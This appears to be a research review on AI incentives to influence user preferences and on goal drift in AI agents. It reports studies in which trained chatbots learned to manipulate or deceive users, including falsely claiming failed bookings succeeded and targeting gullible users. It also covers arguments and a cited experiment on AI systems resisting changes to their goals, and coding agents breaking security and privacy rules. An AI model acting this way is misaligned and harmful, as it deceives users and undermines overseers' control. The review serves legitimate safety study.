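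r̄(π, s_Δ′, θ_Δ) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum covers every policy π′ that never causes the switch. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

If a person would give higher scores on average after her preferences were changed, a system that plans far enough ahead should change them. The proof works because the loss from the switch is fixed, while the gain keeps growing with the number of steps. Suppose changing a viewer's tastes loses the system 1,000 points once and then earns it an extra half point per video. The system recovers the loss after 2,000 videos, which takes less than three weeks for someone who watches 100 short clips a day.

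The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic in his case is much the same. The theorem describes the best policy under an objective but doesn't show that training would find it.

### Why short horizons fail too

A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a long campaign to change someone, but it can still do harm in one step. Suppose a reader who trusts her news feed scores an ordinary article at 2 and a clickbait article at 3. After one clickbait article she is disillusioned, and from then on she scores ordinary articles at 1 and clickbait at 0. Clickbait is still the best first choice for a system with a one-step horizon.

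With a horizon of five steps, the best plan is four ordinary articles followed by one clickbait article, for a total reward of 11. Starting with clickbait yields only 7. If the system makes a new five-step plan after every article, clickbait is always four steps away, so the system never shows it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to increase its reward by building up an addictive viewing habit, which takes many steps.

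There may be no safe planning horizon between short and long ones. In one constructed example, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing preferences gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses only the next recommendation, but session length also depends on all the later ones. Each time the site retrains its predictor on new data, the predictions reflect its latest recommendation policy, and choosing the video with the highest prediction improves on that policy. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads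 to the same policy as explicitly planning for the whole session.

### Which training practices resemble which objective

Carroll and colleagues match ways of training AI systems to the objectives in their model. Some were in use when they wrote in 2024, and others were hypothetical:

| Training practice | Most similar objective |
|---|---|
| Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks or viewing time | Real-time reward |
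| Chatbots that maximise thumbs-up ratings from every turn of a conversation (hypothetical) | Real-time reward |
| Systems that learn a user's preferences once, then maximise the result over long simulated conversations (hypothetical) | Initial reward |
| Chatbots trained on people's comparisons of finished replies | The person's preferences after reading the reply, or her preferences at the next step only |

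Reinforcement learning on clicks resembles real-time reward because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The last row describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for chatbots. It can be read in two ways, depending on what counts as a step. If every word is a step, the reader judges the whole reply with the opinions she has at the end, after any flattery or false confidence has influenced her. If the whole reply is one step, the system looks only one step ahead.

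The resemblance depends on strong assumptions. The system must be able to infer a person's preference state from what it observes. Different people in the same state must change in the same way, and training must cover enough people and situations. If these conditions fail, the learned reward mixes many people's judgements at many moments, and may match nobody's preferences. Carroll and colleagues expect such a mixture to create influence incentives too, since any fixed reward function can, as Derek's initial one does.

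The people who rate replies are also often not the people who will use the system. Training then creates a direct incentive to influence the raters. A chatbot that learned to flatter raters may also flatter users, but the model doesn't predict how much it will.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Another approach is to change how the system learns its objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting to maximise it, and defines two properties that such learning should have.

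Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot alter. The agent's history h then matters only as evidence about which environment μ it is in:

P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) P(μ|h), summed over all environments μ

Learning has the weaker property of being unriggable if the agent's policy does not affect the average reward function it should expect to end up with.

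Suppose a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent she asks tells her. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's. If she knows that her parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one tells her a fact, and her learning is uninfluenceable. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her reward function by choosing whom to ask, and her learning is riggable.

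An agent with riggable learning may accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her mother, because she would then get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point if she asked her father.

Unriggable learning prevents losses of this kind but still allows manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. It is rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50 percent chance that it will end up with the reward for a white win, so the learning is unriggable. The program should still swap, because losing is much easier than winning.

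They propose a remedy based on counterfactuals. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own and put it in the envelope. If they tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if they had never switched it on, changing the contents gains it nothing. More generally, the designer picks a default policy, and the agent should maximise the reward function it would have learned by following that policy.

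Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money for a banker, a stethoscope for a doctor, and two parents to ask. Each move cost 0.1, and the father was closer than the mother. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Judged by that answer, the best policies scored:

| What the agent believes about the parents | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
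|---|---|---|
| They agree, but it doesn't know on which career | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner asks the father because he is nearer, and pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. In the third row, it already knows what the mother will say but still walks over to ask her, because her answer counts only once it has asked. In the last row, it asks neither parent. Although it knows that both would tell it to be a doctor, it gives each career a 50 percent chance of being right until one of them answers, so it estimates that taking the money is worth 5 before costs.

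The drawback of this remedy is that designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can change it while the system is running. The forum post *reward function learning the learning process* says that learning from human feedback is generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. It suggests that some rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits.

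Uninfluenceable learning can also have the wrong target. As the post points out, a system that finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite is uninfluenceable, and so is one that never learns anything. Even a sensible target doesn't stop the system from changing the person. Without his assistant, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet. An assistant that pursues what he would have wanted without it will therefore still push him into a life he hates.

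### Do influence incentives lead to influence?

Even if an objective rewards influence, training may never find a policy that exploits it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds such a policy for language models. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

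The conversations covered four kinds of situation, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training in all of them:

- Users who felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence liked encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
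- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to try it.
- Users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

The smoking case is the closest to Bob's. If the simulated user smoked, the experience was pleasant and later ratings were higher, so the model gained by changing what the user did and how she felt afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. In the other cases, the model mostly exploited desires that users already had or facts they couldn't check. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can teach a model to manipulate feedback, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model to reshape lasting preferences. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, too short for slow changes of taste.

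A model can learn to encourage harmful behaviour even when few users are susceptible. In a further test, only 2 percent of the users tempted by such behaviour rewarded the model for encouraging them, and their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while giving the others appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of 50 conversations would expect to find only one such user.

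Standard safety measures helped only partly. Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers gave the models a private space to reason in, their reasoning mostly justified whatever training had rewarded and showed only some signs of deliberate strategy.

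These findings depend on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work that finds promise in training language models on simulated users. But *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than real people, more eager for a relationship and more like one another. Their feedback also developed differently from real people's over several turns. A model may therefore learn tricks that work on simulated users but fail on people. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters even if only a small minority of people give feedback that rewards harmful behaviour, and they expect more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective.

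Carroll and colleagues describe 2022 work on simulated recommenders, in which a program used the histories of simulated users to estimate their preferences and how those preferences change, without observing either directly. A recommender could in principle learn to exploit such changes in the same way. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still an open question whether commercial recommenders had discovered this kind of harmful long-term influence.

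## Do AI systems change what their users want?

A system that has an incentive to influence people may still fail to change them. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments that randomly assign people different versions of writing assistants, chatbots and news feeds.

Most of these experiments find a change, but often not in what people fundamentally want. Suppose a woman says in a survey that she now prefers to take her worries to a chatbot instead of her sister. She may have learnt that the chatbot gives better advice than she expected, in which case only a belief and a derived preference have changed. Her behaviour may not have changed at all, and she may still phone her sister every evening. Or closeness to her sister may matter less to her than it did, which would be a change in a fundamental preference and could be value drift.

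### Writing assistants and persuasive chatbots

In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about a public issue with a language model that favoured one side, and found that the writers' views shifted. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the bias and that the team did not yet know how long the effect lasted.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, tested the same idea in two experiments with 2,582 people. In a survey after the writing task, participants' stated attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. If people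 had only been learning new arguments, reading them should have changed their opinions about as much. One possible mechanism, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with an AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and build on the AI's. A survey straight after the task can't show whether the new opinions last.

Tomašev and colleagues summarise a study by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average. The effect lasted at least two months. But someone who stops believing that the Moon landing was a hoax has changed her mind about a fact, and may still want exactly what she wanted before.

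Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to measure something closer to a preference. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

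High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and were at 6.8 two weeks later, when 47 people returned. Low ratings, which could be analysed for 26 people, rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change significantly. The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken right after the conversation.

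When people repeat a rating, extreme answers tend to move towards the middle anyway. The chatbot always pushed in that direction, so the design also makes the two effects hard to separate. The neutral condition is a weak check on this, because its ratings started at an average of about 5.6. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a chatbot that pushed some ratings away from the middle would have been a better test. The effects on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts were small and inconsistent. The experiment therefore supports a lasting change in stated judgements about particular cases, but gives little evidence that people's moral outlook changed.

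### Feeds that remember

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American X users to stick for about seven weeks to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the participants, 4,965 completed the final survey.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. For example, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

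Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues propose that feed algorithms can still affect politics because the effects of first exposure outlast the algorithm. On X, that exposure led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Among users who switched the algorithm on, 12 percent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 percent of those who did not. However, the effects of switching the algorithm on and off were measured in different people, since three quarters of users were already on the algorithmic feed, the default, before the experiment.

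If this explanation is right, the lasting change is partly in the list of accounts, and resetting the list might undo a user's new opinions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found a similar effect in a large field experiment. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good, and users remained more engaged after it ended. The study attributes this largely to the recommender, which had learnt from what users did during the campaign and then changed what it showed them. Someone who saw only the clicks might conclude that the campaign had changed users' tastes.

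### Confiding in a chatbot

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, largely at random and regardless of their choice. Afterwards, among the 944 people analyzed, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person.

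Much of this looks like learning. People who talked to the AI thought better afterwards of the emotional support it could give. Those of them who had wanted a human ended up rating the AI as highly as the people who chose AI had rated it beforehand. People found human partners less judgemental than they had feared, but those who had chosen a human got less support than they expected. A person can revise all these beliefs and still want comfort just as much.

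A longer trial, run with OpenAI, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, and asked before and after whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues:

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
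|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group's answers hardly changed, so daily chatbot use was not enough to shift them, and the content of the conversations mattered. However, the trial had no group without AI, and the last survey came at the end of the 28 days. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or did not meet the inclusion criteria. The answers show only whom people said they would choose, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether anyone confided less in friends.

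*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that the updated report on the same trial's other outcomes found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

The way a chatbot responds may also matter. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans either to no chatbot or to three weeks with one that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

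Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from the AI. The gap shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People who used the affirming chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70). Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted while people were using the chatbot, but the time they spent with others did not change detectably.

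The fall in satisfaction is the more interesting result. If a chatbot raises someone's standards so that the same talk with a friend pleases her less, it has changed how she evaluates the talk, not just what she knows the chatbot can do. The data fit this explanation, since satisfaction fell most where the AI came closest to matching other people at making users feel understood. But the conversations with friends may also have got worse, and the study has only users' own reports of them.

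### Wanting more and liking less

The strongest evidence against learning as the full explanation comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

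At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than those that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the advantage was only 4 points. People's sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, users of these versions scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship.

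Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, since addicts can want a drug more as they enjoy it less. Someone who learns that a chatbot is less fun than it first seemed has reason to want it less, so that discovery doesn't explain a rise in wanting. In 23 percent of participants, liking fell while wanting grew. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking versions, one additional person developed this pattern because of them.

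But users' beliefs also changed. Users of the relationship-seeking versions saw the AI as more of a friend, by 14 points, and became somewhat more willing to believe that AI systems are conscious. Someone who thinks they are about to lose a friend may be sad even if their fundamental preferences haven't changed. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

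The relationship-seeking versions of the AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did, but on average these versions did not make this more common. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later. Repeated conversations therefore seem to matter, although the researchers did not randomise people between the two trials.

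Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The companion studies mostly show changes in the first two, partly because the studies were short. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on repeated use of AI, includes among the field's limitations that studies are short and that people behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. The lawyer who gives money 3 percent more weight each year would give it about 0.2 percent more after four weeks, a change none of these experiments could detect.

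### An assistant that remembers past values

Tomašev and colleagues use a mathematical model to study what might happen over longer periods if everyone had a personal assistant. Each user's values are a list of numbers, θ. The environment favours certain values, e, which change over time. At each step, four things move a user's values:

- experience pulls them towards e, at a rate w;
- neighbours pull them towards the neighbours' average;
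- the assistant pulls them towards m, its estimate of the user's values, at a rate α;
- small random changes push them in any direction.

The estimate m is an exponential average of the user's past values, updated at a rate λ. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in the model it measures how strongly the assistant influences the user.

Suppose e moves by v each step, there are no random changes, and all users are identical. Each user then has the same values as her neighbours, so their pull on her is zero. Eventually θ and m also move by v each step, so the gaps between θ, m and e stop changing.

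Like any exponential average of something that drifts steadily, the assistant's estimate lags by v/λ, here behind the user's values. Those values move by w(e − θ) + α(m − θ) per step, which must equal v. Since m − θ is −v/λ, it follows that w(e − θ) = v + αv/λ, and so

e − θ = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

This agrees with the result Tomašev and colleagues derive for a single user, v(α + λ)/(λw). They also prove that the social network has no effect on the population's average values when everyone faces the same environment.

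With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user without an assistant lags 0.1 behind the environment. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 raises the lag to 0.5. If the assistant updated ten times as fast, the lag would fall to 0.14, but its estimate would also be more sensitive to noise.

The user may not notice the larger lag. The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/λ, which is 0.2 here and does not depend on α. In the model, a person relies on an assistant with probability exp(−γ(θ − m)²), which rises as the assistant's estimate gets closer to her own values. At the paper's default of γ = 5, this user relies on her assistant 82 percent of the time, even though it is further behind the environment than she is. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery would make the trap harder to escape by hiding part of the gap.

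All of this assumes that assistants pull users towards the users' own past values, which the human experiments have not tested. The biased writing assistants and X's algorithm moved people towards positions that came from elsewhere, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot pushed people away from their first answers. The affirming chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is closest to the model's assistant, but it produced no statistically significant increase in how certain users felt of their views, compared with the neutral chatbot. This is weak evidence against a strong pull of this kind. Nobody has measured α for a real assistant, so the value of 0.2 is only an illustration.

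### Lock-in across a population

Lock-in, where past preferences become entrenched and resist revision, is clearest in the model after a sudden change. With the numbers above, if e jumps once and then stays constant, a user without an assistant closes 90 percent of the gap in 22 steps. A user with the assistant needs 133 steps because its estimate still reflects her old values and pulls her back toward them.

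Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and their assistants, with values in 60 dimensions. Populations took longer to recover from a shock as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. With α = 0.5, users were still far from the new environment when the simulation ended 120 steps later, and were still using their assistants heavily.

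The paper describes the second population as trapped, but it also proves that the base model always returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. With the paper's default values for the other settings, the equations imply that the remaining gap at α = 0.5 halves about every 89 steps. Lock-in is therefore a long delay in this case, and 120 steps are too few to distinguish it from a permanent trap. A long delay can still be serious if the environment changes again before people catch up.

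In an extension of the model, people's values also influence the environment, as voters influence laws. If the environment moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ, outside forces that would move it by v per step alone now move it by only

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

With κ = 0.05 and the earlier values of w, α and λ, social change slows to 29 percent of its original speed, compared with 67 percent without assistants. Slower change also makes the lag smaller, which could look like an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues call this effect double stagnation.

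Assistants can also make groups more alike. Suppose two communities never meet, and their environments favour values of +1 and −1. If assistants learn only from their users, each community eventually reaches the value its environment favours. Now suppose developers also pull every assistant's estimate towards a common value of 0, at the same rate as the assistant learns from its user. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, so half the difference between them disappears. In this case, the lost difference does not return with time, because the developers' pull never stops.

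### Loosening the assistant's hold

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which α falls when the user's values are far from e and returns to normal once she has caught up. In their simulation of a sudden shock, a fixed α of 0.8 held the user near her old values, while the adaptive version let her move away from them. But if only α was adjusted, the assistant's estimate stayed near her old values and pulled her part of the way back when α recovered. Also raising λ during the change largely solved this, because the assistant then learnt her new values in time.

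But the proposed rule requires the assistant to know e, the values the user would do best to hold, and people argue all their lives about what those values are. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need a substitute signal, and their simulations do not test one. The user's satisfaction is an obvious candidate, but it is risky because a system may be able to raise it by changing her.

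The model also assumes that moving towards e is always good for people. Users' scores depend on how close they and their assistants are to e, so the proof that a stronger pull towards the past always lowers those scores follows largely from how the model defines success. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some social changes are harmful. If a society is becoming more tolerant of cruelty, for example, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values protects them, and adaptive alignment would weaken that protection just as the pressure to conform grew.

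## Value drift in AI agents themselves

An assistant can protect a person's earlier values only if its own objective does not change. Many AI agents are now language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They repeatedly read a record of the task so far, take an action and add the result to the record. The goal such an agent pursues can change during a task, through what it stores between tasks, or through further training.

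### Context, memory and training

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same during a task. Only its context, the text it reads before each action, changes. The context starts with the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, and grows with each message and each action the agent takes. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions.

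Many agents also save notes or summaries, which their software adds to the context of later tasks. The weights still don't change, but a note that a client cares most about speed can affect the agent's work for months.

Further training changes the weights, so it can alter what a model does in every later conversation. For example, when Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, the chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour.

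By Bowles's standard, a preference must persist and carry over to new situations. A change that comes from training can meet both conditions, but a change that comes from the context ends with the task. When a model keeps notes between tasks, whether its preferences have changed depends on whether the notes count as part of the agent. If they don't, a note is just another input. If they do, a note that changes what the agent pursues across many tasks can be a real preference change, unless it only records a new fact.

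Another reason for caution about changes within a task is that a goal in a system prompt resembles a derived preference, because it rests on a trained disposition to follow instructions. Similarly, an employee whose boss tells her to cut a fund's emissions may care only about doing her job, not about emissions. The agent can drop the goal because it now reads its instructions differently, even though its disposition to follow them hasn't changed.

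### The case for goal preservation

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to keep its present goals. If an agent that loves books could change itself into one that wants to burn them, the change would be a disaster by its present goal, because its future self would work against everything it now wants.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the system for storing a different function. The function might take up so much space that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and tell its rivals to deter attacks.

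*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an early proof that an agent will never change its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly raises expected value, as judged by its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether an agent keeps its utility function depends heavily on how it evaluates the future.

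Suppose a chess program values each win at 1, wins 60 percent of its games and has a discount factor of 0.9. It could rewrite its utility function so that every result counts as 1. It would then play carelessly and win only 10 percent of its games. The three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would score the options as follows:

| Agent | How it scores the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
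|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how it will really play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it may do so by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove that any changes it makes to itself are harmless by the standard of its original utility function.

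Hedonistic scoring works like the real-time reward that favoured turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Realistic scoring works like the initial reward objective and carries the same risk of lock-in. A realistic agent will resist correction if designers give it the wrong goal, and it will have a reason to stop learning if they want it to learn its goal gradually.

The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that giving up a goal is not irrational in the way Omohundro's argument requires. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. She never neglects a goal while she has it.

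One critic replies that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she still wants the wall blue but passes up a necessary means to it. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a co-author answers that failing at a goal doesn't matter instrumentally once the agent has abandoned it, but accepts that AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons, including how people build them.

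The content of Marian's goal is a better guide to her behaviour than whether she is irrational. If she wants the wall to end up blue even if she later stops wanting that, she will press the button. If she only wants to act on whatever goal she has at the time, she has no reason to press it. Everitt and colleagues define their realistic agent as having the first kind of goal, so their theorem can't show that real systems will be like it.

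The argument therefore applies only to an agent that has a coherent goal for the future, foresees a change to it and can prevent that change. Language-model agents often fall short on all three conditions. Developers don't write a utility function into them, and their dispositions can vary with context. Goal drift is hard to foresee because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible at the time. Developers also normally control training, so agents have little ability to prevent it from changing their goals.

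There is some evidence on the other side. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt had told them to. This behavior fits the argument better than goal drift does, because a model can learn in advance that its developers plan to retrain it.

### A trading agent under pressure

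Arike and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that favoured the other goal, though none of them contained an instruction to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget the agent put into stocks that served its goal without this pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2.

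When the prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. When the prompt also told the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the other, drift nearly disappeared. Much of the drift therefore seems to come from instructions that didn't rule out other aims. Pressure was also most effective when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which the models had been trained to value before the task began.

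In a second test, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means of cutting emissions, then had to switch back to cutting emissions on its own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), even with added pressure. Agents failed to sell their old, polluting stocks more often than they bought new ones.

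Having the original goal far back in the context explains little of the drift by itself. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most drift scores were much lower. When they instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. A high drift score also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has acquired a new goal, because an agent that only copies random text buys no stocks and so scores high too.

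The best evidence of a changed goal is what the agents said. The researchers added pressure to the second test and asked each agent at the end what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named something close to profit in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's stated goal had changed along with its trades, but only within that context.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

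*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. When explicitly prompted to maximise profit, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and continued for ten steps.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Every takeover began from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may depend on that run's details. Still, the newer models had the same weights as in the first test and the system prompt was still in the context, so a record of another agent's behaviour was enough to change what they did.

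In tests where the goal switched from low emissions to profit partway through, many models identified the new goal but didn't fully carry it out. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept their old, low-emission ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, which they measure as

0.5 − 0.5 × (investment that serves the goal − investment that doesn't) / total

Suppose an agent takes over a fund with $30 million in the wrong stocks and invests $1 million correctly in each of ten quarters. The wrong stocks still make up $30 million of the fund's $40 million, so the agent's score is 0.75, although every new investment served its goal. This looks more like incomplete work than changed values. Unclear instructions can also raise the score. In the takeover test under pressure, GPT-5 mini followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included existing stocks,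 though this made little difference to most other models.

Menon and colleagues also edited the system prompt after 15 steps, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They may have overlooked the edit rather than defended their original goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched goals when it could reason first, which makes an oversight more likely.

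In a hospital version of the test, the agent was told to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, while staff messages and deaths in the queue pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most newer models followed their instructions, and they recovered from inherited drift more often than in the trading test. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this case, so drift scores measure how closely an agent follows its goal, not whether the goal is good.

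### Coding agents and the values they start with

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. In one case, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. In the reverse case, the rule favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed. The researchers ran each condition ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

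When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and in every run by the ninth task. Another language model checked only for deliberate violations and found that these also rose, from none at the start to 100 percent of runs. There was no comparable drift in the other direction. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also often broke a rule against anonymising user data after seeing comments about privacy concerns, but almost never without such comments. Grok Code Fast 1 instead tended to abandon a privacy rule in response to comments in favour of more useful data.

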